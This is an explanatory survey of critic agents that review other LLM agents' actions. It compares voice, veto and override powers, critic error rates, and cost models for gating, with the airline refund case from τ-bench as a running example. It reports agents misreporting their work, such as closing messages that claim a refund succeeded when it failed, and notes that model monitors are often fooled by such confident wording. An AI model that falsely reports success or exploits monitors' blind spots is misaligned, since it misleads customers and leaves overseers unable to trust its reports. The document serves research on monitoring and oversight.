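# Critic agents in multi-agent LLM pipelines: power to block or only to advise

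## What is a critic agent, and what powers can it have?

A critic agent is a component of an AI system that judges the work of another component. Typically, a language model does a task, such as answering a customer or writing code, and a second model or an ordinary program reviews what the first one proposes. Some critics can only comment, others can block an action, and a few can replace it with their own decision.

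The component under review is a large language model (LLM) agent, which *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) defines as "a language model in a control loop". The model receives a goal, calls tools, reads the results and continues until it decides that it has finished. To call a tool, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, for instance "cancel reservation" and a booking number, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. Because the model can act only through this software, a builder can put a check between the request and its execution. A gate is a point in the process where nothing passes until a check approves it.

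A multi-agent pipeline divides a job among several agents. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis system at the company Isotopes AI with more than fifty agents. A planner breaks the user's request into steps and sets the criteria for an acceptable result in advance. Other agents write and run the code, critics compare the output with those criteria, and only approved work moves on. The agent that does the task is called the working agent. Its critic has many other names in the literature, including reviewer, verifier, monitor and guardrail. The critic may be a model critic, which is a language model that gives a judgement, or a programmed check, which is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input.

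A separate critic is useful because an agent that has misread a rule will probably misread it again when it checks its own work. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues run their writers and critics on models from different companies, hoping that the two will not share blind spots. Afoud and Wu also worry that an agent working alone has no way of giving up. In their pilot study, a small model answered questions that each required four linked look-ups. The two versions without outside checks answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a step or token limit. A version with binding checks answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that forty-seven runs with one small model are weak evidence of how much a critic improves accuracy, but the difference in how the runs ended is clear. Critics also make errors of their own, which can undo correct work.

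### What the critic reviews

A critic can check a plan before anything runs, a single action around the time it runs, or a finished output. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, of which 15 check before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards; the rest fit none of these categories. Each timing has a drawback. Checking a whole plan requires a complete plan, a check on one action cannot account for later ones, and a review of the complete record comes too late to prevent harm.

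What a critic reviews does not determine how much authority it has. A plan critic may be able to reject the plan, as in the Isotopes system, or it may send remarks that the planner is free to ignore. Timing only limits what a critic could block. It cannot block a refund that has already gone out, but it can still hold back a finished report before the user sees it. Papers often blur the question of what a critic reviews with the question of what authority it has. Dantas and colleagues separate systems that observe and report a violation from systems that observe and intervene, and note that the literature calls both "runtime monitoring". Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, goes further and treats authority as the variable to study, because two systems can reach different decisions even when their reviewers write exactly the same recommendation.

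### The levels of authority

One example can illustrate all the levels. It comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built at the company Sierra and used in several studies of critics. An agent serves customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has database tools and a written policy, and a language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as an airplane mode switch on a mock phone, so the agent must talk the customer through a repair. In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added voice calls and a banking domain built on 698 documents.

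The airline's policy lets a customer cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers can always cancel, while economy passengers can cancel only if they bought travel insurance that covers their reason. The policy document warns the agent that the cancellation tool doesn't check any of these rules. Suppose a customer bought an uninsured economy ticket three days ago and wants a refund because their plans changed. The customer pleads, and the working agent prepares to call the cancellation tool. The agent should instead refuse politely and leave the booking unchanged.

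A critic with the least authority only records what it finds. The cancellation goes through, the refund starts, and the critic logs the policy breach. An auditor may find the log entry later and a developer may use it to improve the agent, but it doesn't change the outcome for this booking.

A critic that comments after the fact sends its finding to the working agent, again after the reservation has been cancelled. The agent can admit the mistake to the customer or try to repair it, but it has no easy way to do so here because the τ-bench airline has no tool that restores a cancelled reservation.

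A critic can warn the working agent before it acts, while the booking still exists. The critic points out that the ticket is uninsured and more than 24 hours old, and the working agent then decides whether to drop the call or treat the customer's story as an exception and cancel anyway. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a version of this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, in which software tells the agent at each turn what the state of the task requires, and the agent can still disobey. The heed rate is the share of warnings after which an agent drops or changes its action, and it limits how much good warnings can do.

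When a critic blocks with reasons, the software does not run the call, and the working agent receives an explanation and may try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail returns brief feedback and the agent proposes a revised action from the same starting point. In the airline case, the agent should use its second attempt to explain the rule to the customer rather than repeat the same call with an argument for bending the rule.

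A critic may also block and end the task. In *OSGuard* this happens when the agent has used up its attempts without approval, and the benchmark counts the episode as a failure. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a less abrupt ending, in which the guardrail permanently blocks the tool call and passes the whole history to a human. For the airline customer, an abrupt end correctly protects the booking, but if the same customer also wanted to add a suitcase to another trip, that legitimate request goes unanswered.

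Finally, the critic may replace the decision with its own, either by sending the refusal to the customer itself or by swapping the forbidden call for a permitted one. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a checker written in the proof language Lean, can return a denied call to the model for correction, or it can repair the call and prove that the repair complies with the rules. Ali tests a much cruder arrangement, in which the reviewer's recommendation becomes the final decision whenever the software can parse it.

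Recording, commenting and warning are forms of voice, because the working agent can still carry out the action. Both kinds of block are a veto. Replacing the decision is an override, a separate power because a veto can only prevent actions. Zhang and colleagues cite an old result from the theory of security monitors showing that a monitor which can only refuse cannot force an action. Suppose a customer's insurance covers a cancellation, but the working agent wrongly refuses to cancel. A critic with a veto over outgoing messages could hold back the refusal, but the booking would stay uncancelled until the working agent proposed cancelling it. A critic with an override could cancel the booking itself. But it could also do damage that a veto cannot, by cancelling a booking that the working agent had correctly left alone.

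Real designs do not always fit their labels. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the reviewer chooses between running the call, refusing it and asking a person, and it should ask when, for example, the authorization is unclear or the effect is irreversible. The call waits for the person's answer, so this is a veto that the person can lift. The verifier that Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested on τ-bench in *The Verifier Tax* can reject an action and demand a revision, but it cannot block the action indefinitely. The working agent has three attempts per turn, after which its last proposal goes through by default so that the conversation can continue. If the agent proposed the same forbidden cancellation all three times, the cancellation would go through. Deployed coding tools also mix these powers. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user can attach checks that only observe, checks that deny a tool call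 and give the reason, and checks that rewrite the call.

### Outcomes and measures

Whatever powers it has, a critic flags some actions and passes others, and either decision can be right or wrong. Flagging the cancellation of the uninsured ticket is a caught error, while approving that cancellation is a missed error. If a customer booked last night and is entitled to cancel, stopping the cancellation is a false block, and letting it through is a correct pass.

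The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are bad.

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action (100) | 80 caught errors | 20 missed errors |
| Correct action (900) | 45 false blocks | 855 correct passes |

The base rate, the share of actions that are bad before any review, is 10% here. Recall is the share of bad actions that the critic flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct actions that it flags, here 5%. Because correct actions are so much more common than bad ones, 45 of the 125 flags, more than a third, land on correct work. If the critic has voice alone, the upper-left and lower-left cells show only warnings, which the working agent can ignore. At a heed rate of 50% on the good warnings, 40 of the 80 errors the critic flagged would still happen, and a mistaken warning would do harm only if the working agent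 followed it.

Counts of single actions do not show whether the customer got what they came for, so studies also score whole tasks. Sah and colleagues give each task *i* a reward Rᵢ, which is 1 if the database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise, and a violation mark Vᵢ, which is 1 if the agent broke a safety rule at any point. Over *n* tasks:

- task success rate: SR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ
- safe success rate: SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)
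- unsafe success rate: USR = SR − SSR

An agent can easily produce an unsafe success by cancelling a ticket that the customer is allowed to cancel, but without first getting the explicit "yes" that the policy requires. Yao and colleagues concede that their score cannot detect this violation, because the database is still correct. Measuring safe success also reveals the opposite failure, in which a critic blocks every tool call and so prevents nearly all violations but completes almost nothing.

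The remaining measure is reliability. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all *k* independent attempts, averaged over tasks; pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. By contrast, pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the pass^k estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick *k* successful trials divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* trials. An agent with six successes in eight trials has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of 15/70, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 tests, had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 below 25%.

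Those scores are out of date. Sierra reports that frontier models now routinely exceed 80% pass^1 on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which leaves a critic fewer errors to catch and more correct work to obstruct. The older airline results also rest partly on faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. According to its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26, some of the faulty answer keys cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. This affects the example directly, because a critic that correctly vetoes such a cancellation turns a scored success into a scored failure. Sierra corrected wrong expected actions in the March 2026 release, so the benchmark version matters when a study reports that a veto lowered task success.

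## How often are critics wrong?

The hypothetical critic in the table above caught 80% of bad actions and flagged only 5% of correct ones. Few real model critics have achieved both. A critic may let through almost no failed runs or as many as two-thirds of them, depending on the model, its instructions and the information it is given. Critics that miss few failures often reject a third or more of the good work. Most of these measurements come from critics that read a whole run after it has ended, so a wrong flag is only a false alarm, but the same mistake by a critic with a veto would block correct work.

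### Missed errors

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, used multimodal models as critics to judge about 1,300 runs by agents that use simulated websites and desktop applications. Each critic saw the task and the full run as screenshots and actions, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". The researchers compared these verdicts with the benchmarks' scripted checks, after repairing some faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 Lite caught 34% of the failed runs, GPT-4.1 caught 64%, and GPT-5, the best of the group, caught 78%. False alarms were less common than missed failures, at 4% of successful runs for Gemini 2.5 Lite and 14% for GPT-5.

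Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed work agreement bias. In one example, the user wants the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searches for the product, puts the first result in the cart and stops, without sorting by price or checking out. The critic writes a justification and approves the run. The bias persisted across 28 scoring templates. Majority voting over several verdicts barely helped, because a single verdict on failed shopping and browsing runs was right only about half the time, and voting doesn't correct a critic that is usually wrong about a case. Critics from a different model family than the agent showed the same bias, so it is not just leniency towards a model's own work.

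Agents can also mislead a critic by reporting success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies this "false success", in which, for example, an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through while the database shows no refund. Of 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed, and in 36% of those failures the closing message claimed success. The share was close to half on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom, and it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani classified the messages by matching typical phrases, and a manual check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels. A second benchmark, AppWorld, needs no phrase matching because its agents record success or failure in a database field. There, 76% of the failed runs with such a record claimed success, although the agents used older models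 and Advani excluded agent designs that always record success.

Five model critics, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, tried to tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a critic rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best combination of critic and prompt scored 0.64. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 when it was shown the full task specification, which the agent never had.

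The critics apparently took confident wording as evidence that the work was finished. They rated agents that admitted failure as far more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success, although both groups had failed. Sonnet 4.5 did best when Advani deleted the closing message. On AppWorld, where there is no closing message, critics treated long sequences of calls as a sign of progress even if the calls had only read data. Such cues may be a fair guide in general, since 82% of the τ²-bench runs succeeded, but false successes show the same cues as real ones.

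The transcripts did contain better clues, since a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. Advani reports that this classifier catches 72% of false successes when it flags a tenth of the runs, against 13% for the best critic, but that comparison overstates the gap. The precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the critic's. Even a perfect critic that flagged a tenth of the runs in the critic's test would catch only about 22% of the false successes there.

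### False alarms, and what newer models have changed

A critic can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built 100 correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent and 300 runs with one planted fault each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs, so its verdicts didn't help tell faulty runs from correct ones. The larger Qwen2.5 14B, which saw only the customer's request and the final reply, caught 61% of the faults and flagged 33% of the correct runs. Much of that 61% was luck, because four of the six fault types, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply unchanged. On these, the critic flagged faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they were made from.

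Newer models miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three critics' verdicts with human verdicts on 140 runs by a web agent. They tested two existing critics, WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge, each on its original model and then on the newer GPT-5.2. The third was their own Universal Verifier.

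| Critic | Model | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

As a gate, WebJudge with GPT-5.2 would have rejected more than half of the successful runs. GPT-5.2 offered a better tradeoff on a second set of 106 runs, where it cut WebVoyager's missed errors from 60% to 28% and raised its false alarms only from 12% to 18%. On the same runs, the Universal Verifier missed 8% of errors and had a false alarm rate of 31%. Human error may explain some of these disagreements between critics and annotators. When annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they reversed about one in six of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

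False alarms often happen because the critic overlooks or cannot see evidence that the task succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes some critics that rely too heavily on the last screenshot and others that reject a completed task because the change, such as the deletion of a database item, does not appear on the screen.

Finding the exact step at which a run went wrong remains hard even for recent models. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in long runs from software engineering, computer use and science. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then tried to find it. At best, a model found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. On the easier question of whether a run had gone wrong at all, every model tended either to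 flag correct runs or to miss failures. These results are discouraging for a critic with a veto over single actions, which needs to object at the right step. However, judging one action as it comes up may be easier than searching a finished run of up to 200 steps.

### When a critic makes the result worse

Studies since 2023 have found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones (reviewed in Du, Liu and colleagues, *The Critic Can Hurt*, 2026). Some apparent gains disappeared when researchers stopped using the answer key to tell the model when to revise. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect of self-correction varies with the task. A separately trained critic can also be wrong. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to find bugs in code, caught more bugs than paid human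 reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist.

A critic's effect also depends on when it comments. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested this with Biomni, an agent that answers research questions about single-cell biology by analysing real datasets. GPT-4o graded its answers to 50 questions from 1 to 5. When Biomni ran on GPT-OSS-120B, a critic that commented at the end of the analysis raised the average score from 2.08 to 2.40. When it ran on Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the same kind of critic lowered the score from 1.85 to 1.73, a drop not much larger than the variation between runs. A critic that commented on the initial plan lowered the score with both models, to 1.92 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.56 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

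In one Qwen3 run, the end critic seems to have improved weak answers and damaged stronger ones. The average score of the 33 lowest-scoring answers rose from 1.20 to 1.48, while that of the 13 middling ones fell from 2.66 to 2.09 and that of the four best fell from 4.67 to 3.64. Part of this is probably chance, because an answer that scored unusually well or badly the first time tends to score closer to the average on a second attempt.

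Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often a critic with the power to override turned wrong answers into right ones (the repair rate) and right answers into wrong ones (the harm rate). A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and gave its own answer, and the critic's answer replaced the executor's. GPT-4o had a repair rate of 5.20% and a harm rate of 0.89%. The rates were 3.04% and 1.90% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2.66% and 0.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

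Barrak does not state the denominator for these rates. If they are shares of all questions, every critic fixed more answers than it spoiled. If the repair rate is a share of wrong answers and the harm rate a share of right ones, Claude may have spoiled more than it fixed. Out of 100 answers of which 85 were right, it would have spoiled about 1.6 and fixed about 0.5. The figures also cannot be used to rank the three models as critics, because each reviewed a different mix of executors.

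Du and colleagues offer the most careful account of when a critic does damage. They define critic safety as the question of whether, and under what conditions, adding a critic improves, preserves or degrades an otherwise identical search. Their test case is automated machine learning, in which software looks for a good way to build a predictive model from a table of data. For each dataset, the researchers trained and scored 96 candidate designs in advance. A search then tries eight of them, one per round, and returns the one with the best validation score. With the critic, a language model reads the results so far, comments on them and names the next candidate. Without it, the search picks at random. The effect of the critic on a dataset *D* is

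Δ(D) = J(critic) − J(no critic)

where J is the expected test score of the returned design. The score is again an area under the curve, this time for the predictive model's own rankings. A second random search indicates how much results vary by luck, and an oracle that always picks the best remaining candidate marks the ceiling.

Llama 3.1 8B did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03, but on one dataset the score fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The oracle would have gained less than 0.01 over random search, so in this test the critic could lower the score far more than it could raise it. The losses nearly disappeared on the three datasets where the researchers allowed 20 rounds and 250 candidates. Because a single model call both wrote the criticism and chose the next candidate, the experiment cannot show whether bad criticism or bad choices caused the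 losses.

The search keeps the best design found so far, so a bad suggestion can waste a round but cannot undo earlier progress. The direction of the critic's errors therefore matters more than their number. A non-directional error sends the search to a random candidate, which is what it would have tried without a critic. When the researchers replaced every choice made by a good search strategy with a random choice, the final score fell by less than 0.005. A directional error steers the search towards poor candidates, for instance when the critic keeps favouring a type of model that suits the data badly. Most searches tolerated even deliberate misdirection until it affected 60% to 90% of rounds, after which losses grew. They could tolerate this much because one to three good rounds were usually enough to find a strong design.

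Du and colleagues condense this into a simple model with three quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the critic is competent in a given round, meaning that it picks the best of *m* randomly drawn candidates.
- *m* is therefore the number of random draws that one competent choice is worth.
- *β* (beta) is the probability that the critic picks a candidate that cannot beat the best one so far.

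In the remaining rounds, a share of 1 − q − β, the critic does no better or worse than a random pick. A competent round is worth *m* random draws, a random round is worth one, and a misdirected round is worth none. The expected value of a round, in random draws, is

qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β

Suppose a critic picks the best of m candidates in a fraction q of rounds and misdirects the search in a fraction β. A search without a critic gets one draw per round, so the critic can help only if q(m − 1) > β. For example, a critic that picks the best of three candidates in 30% of rounds must misdirect the search in fewer than 60% of rounds to help.

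Meeting this condition does not guarantee a benefit. Suppose that half of all candidates are excellent and that *q* = 0.3, *m* = 3 and *β* = 0.3. The condition holds because 0.6 is greater than 0.3, but a round with the critic finds an excellent candidate with probability 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4625, compared with 0.5 for a random pick. When good candidates are common, choosing the best of three adds little, and a wasted round gives up a good chance of success. Du and colleagues did not measure *q*, *m* or *β* for real critics, so the condition explains the pattern but cannot show whether a particular critic helps. The condition also assumes that a reliable score protects earlier progress. A customer-service agent has no such score, so bad advice could lead it to undo correct work.

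### When critics do better

Critics improve when they can check the work against something other than the agent's own account. In Mohammadi's test, the 14B model that had been guessing from the final reply was shown every step and told to check each one. It then caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the reply itself. Planted faults in a scripted setting are probably easier to spot than an agent's natural mistakes, but the size of the improvement suggests that many critics fail because they lack evidence.

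It also helps if the critic decides what success requires before it looks at the run. Andrade and colleagues had the critic describe good behaviour from the task and the opening screenshot alone before judging. GPT-5's recall rose from 78% to 87%, with almost no change in false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 55% to 76%, but its false alarms doubled from 6% to 12%. When the critic supervised a web agent as it worked, the usual method raised task completion from 45% to 46%, and the two-step method raised it to 54%. On a simulated robot task, the usual critic lowered success from 24% to 16%, while the two-step critic raised it to 32%. The Universal Verifier similarly writes its criteria from the task alone, then searches the screenshots for evidence on each one.

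The case for giving critics tools is plausible but less well tested. Andrade and colleagues report that agreement bias persisted when critics had lookup tools. Tools that show the state of the task may be more useful. Rahman and colleagues found that worker agents still solved 72% of software tasks after a first mistake, because failing tests and error messages revealed the problem, but only 19% of computer-use tasks, where such feedback is scarcer. A critic that can run the tests or query the database would have the same signals, but it would also have to act on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

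A critic stronger than the working agent helps, but not reliably. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias grew as the agent became more capable relative to the critic, yet GPT-4.1 still missed 36% of failures by agents built on weaker models. Du and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random search on all six datasets they tried, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did worse than random on five of them. Training on labelled mistakes can make up for a critic's small size. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter critic that located first mistakes better than the much larger general models. When used to choose among several finished attempts by the same agent, Scout raised task success from 81.8% to 90.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software repairs of SWE-bench.

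## When is a veto worth more than advice?

A veto blocks every action the critic flags, including correct ones flagged by mistake, while advice lets the working agent decide whether to proceed. The better design depends on how often the critic is right, how much harm comes from allowing a bad action or blocking a correct one, and how well the agent tells good warnings from bad ones.

### Comparing the costs

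A simple comparison uses the base rate *p*, the critic's recall *r* and its false-positive rate *f*, along with four more quantities:

- *L* is the cost of a bad action that takes effect.
- *C* is the cost of losing a correct action.
- *h_t* is the heed rate for true warnings, those about bad actions.
- *h_f* is the heed rate for false warnings, those about correct actions.

Actions that the critic does not flag take effect under both designs, so only flagged actions matter. A proposal is both bad and flagged with probability pr. A veto stops all such actions, while an agent that only receives advice goes ahead with a share 1 − h_t of them. A proposal is correct but flagged with probability (1 − p)f. A veto loses all of these, while advice saves the share 1 − h_f in which the agent rightly ignores the warning. The veto is therefore cheaper when

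p r (1 − h_t) L > (1 − p) f (1 − h_f) C

The left side is the harm that a veto prevents and advice does not, and the right side is the good work that is lost under a veto but not under advice. A veto is equivalent to advice with both heed rates equal to 1.

The inequality assumes a single critic whose errors are independent across steps. It also assumes that a heeded warning causes the same loss as a block and that an ignored warning adds no loss. It classifies actions only as good or bad, whereas Ali shows that the right amount of authority also depends on how many proposals obey the rules without being the best available.

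Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5% are bad. The critic has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so on average it flags 40 of the 50 bad actions and 47.5 of the 950 correct ones. The agent heeds 70% of the true warnings and 40% of the false ones.

| Design | Bad actions that take effect | Correct actions lost | Cost if L = 10, C = 1 | Cost if L = 2, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
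| No critic | 50 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Voice | 22 | 19 | 239 | 63 |
| Veto | 10 | 47.5 | 147.5 | 67.5 |

The veto prevents 12 more bad actions than advice does, but it also loses 28.5 more correct ones. It is the better choice if a bad action does more than 28.5/12, or about 2.4, times as much harm as losing a correct one.

This break-even ratio rises quickly as the working agent improves. If only 1% of its actions are bad, the same critic flags 8 bad actions and 49.5 correct ones, and the ratio is about 12. A less accurate critic also raises the ratio. If the critic judged single actions with the error rates of WebJudge on GPT-5.2 (7% missed errors and 57% false alarms), the ratio would be about 23 at the original 5% base rate and heed rates.

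### When advice has an advantage

The difference between a veto and advice shrinks as the agent heeds more warnings. If it heeded 97% of true warnings and 94% of false ones, the break-even ratio would still be 2.4, but the veto would prevent only 1.2 more bad actions per thousand than advice and lose 2.85 more correct ones. Some models may already be close to this point, since Zhang and colleagues measured 85% to 100% compliance with instructions not to act.

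Advice can beat both a full veto and having no critic only if the agent heeds true warnings more often than false ones (h_t > h_f). If it heeds both at the same rate, however low, advice works like a veto applied to a random share of the flags. Its expected loss then lies between that of a full veto and that of no critic, so one of those is always at least as good. In the example, advice beats both when *L* is between about 0.7 and 2.4 times *C*.

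An agent can tell correct warnings from mistaken ones when it has information the critic lacks, such as proof of insurance the customer has already supplied. But an agent that has misread the cancellation policy may dismiss a correct warning because it treats its misreading as information the critic lacks.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can overrule a subordinate's proposal but must spend effort to find out whether it is good. An uninformed superior approves the proposal for fear of choosing something worse, so the subordinate has real authority. A critic with a veto but little evidence is in a similar position to the uninformed superior. If it approves nearly everything, its recall is close to zero and the veto adds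 almost nothing. A critic that can only comment still has real authority if the agent heeds every warning.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that overloaded superiors lose control because they have too little time to study each decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* describes a similar problem with human reviewers, who learn to approve cases without checking them carefully when guards send them every uncertain one. Heed rates, which the inequality treats as fixed, may therefore fall as warnings increase. The analogy is limited because an informed superior in the economic model never makes a mistake and so never issues a false block.

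### What the costs include

Irreversible actions raise *L*. A bad edit to a draft may take a minute to undo, but the airline agent cannot restore a cancelled booking. A critic can therefore reasonably have a veto over cancellations but only advise on the wording of replies in the same pipeline.

The losses L and C also determine the threshold at which a critic with a veto should block an action. If an action is bad with probability *q*, letting it through causes an average loss of qL, and blocking it causes an average loss of (1 − q)C. Blocking causes the smaller loss when *q* is above C/(L + C), which is about 9% for L = 10 and C = 1, and 33% for L = 2 and C = 1. A lower threshold raises recall but usually causes more false blocks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a classical result from statistics to show that the available evidence limits how good this tradeoff can be. No rule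 or combination of critics using the same evidence can exceed that limit, so improving on the best possible rule requires better evidence.

The size of *C* depends largely on what the agent does after a block. If it can find another permitted route, a false block may add only one model call, but if it gives up, the customer may lose the whole task. Even a correct block can have side effects. In *AgentGuard (2026)*, reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with learned guardrails and found 55 in which the intervention left harmless, feasible work undone. If such side effects average *K* per correct block or heeded true warning, *L* in the inequality becomes *L* − *K*, which weakens the case for a veto. Dantas and colleagues also point out that stopping individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

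### Long tasks

Even a very low false-positive rate matters when a critic reviews every step. Suppose an agent takes 200 correct steps and the critic wrongly flags 0.4% of correct actions. The chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

To keep the chance of blocking at least one correct action in such a task below 10%, a critic with a veto could wrongly flag at most about one correct action in 1,900. If the critic could only advise and the agent heeded 40% of its false warnings, the agent would give up at least one correct action in about 27% of such tasks.

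Harmful actions accumulate in the same way. If 0.5% of steps are harmful, the critic catches 80% of them, and the agent heeds 70% of correct warnings, then at least one harmful action takes effect in about 36% of 200-step tasks if the critic can only advise and 18% if it can veto. Task length therefore doesn't determine whether a veto is better. If one false block ends the task, the critic in the first example would end more than half of otherwise flawless runs. If the agent can recover from false blocks, an average of 0.8 per run may matter little.

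These calculations assume that steps are independent, which is often untrue of real critics and agents. A critic that misunderstands a rule will tend to make the same mistake whenever the rule applies. For a given average false-positive rate, this clustering leaves some tasks with no false blocks, but in the affected tasks the agent may meet the same false block each time it retries. Blocking can also change what the agent proposes next. Ray shows that, because of this, an agent's performance with a gate may not be predictable from logs of it running without one.

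Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, observed how disruptive this feedback can be. They trained a small critic to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail. On unseen tasks, it rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, much like a veto, or kept the action and added a warning. The table gives success rates on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents. The ranges cover versions with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence.

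| Working agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 53–55% | 50–51% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 69–70% | 67% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 38–39% | 35–37% |

The warnings did slightly more damage than the vetoes, even though they did not undo any of the agent's actions. This contradicts the assumption that a warning is harmless unless the agent drops the flagged action. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded at once. In these runs, the agent abandoned a correct answer and started needless searches, which triggered further interventions. Making the warnings more specific did not reliably help, since it raised Qwen's success rate from 50% to 54% but lowered MiniMax's from 37% to 25%.

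Vasudev and colleagues use a simpler inequality that measures these effects directly. An intervention helps if the share of tasks it rescues exceeds the share it spoils:

failure rate × recovery rate > success rate × disruption rate

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, Qwen failed 89% of the time without a critic. Interventions turned about 12% of those failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. Because Qwen had so few successes to lose, these rates still predicted a net gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, success rose by one to three percentage points. Both interventions were deliberately crude, so better designs may do less damage. The pilot method is useful because it measures disruption that a critic's accuracy score doesn't.

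### What a refusal cannot do

The cost comparison covers only actions that the agent proposes. A critic that can only veto cannot correct an agent that fails to act. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the classic account of this limit, considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation of such a rule occurs at a definite point and no later step can repair it, so the monitor can stop the program just before that point.

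In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller can stop acting. In the airline case, a gate can enforce "never cancel without the customer's consent" but not "always cancel when an entitled customer asks".

Schneider also considers telling the program about a violation so that it can try a different step. This feedback does not enlarge the set of rules a monitor can enforce. A critic that gives reasons for a block may therefore help an agent finish more tasks, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will take the right action next.

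*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress and insert actions as well as halt a program. In its market example, a monitor holds back the taking of apples until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If such delays make no difference, the monitor can enforce any rule that it can check on a finite run. But if every permitted action must go through immediately, it can generally enforce only safety properties, like a monitor that can only halt.

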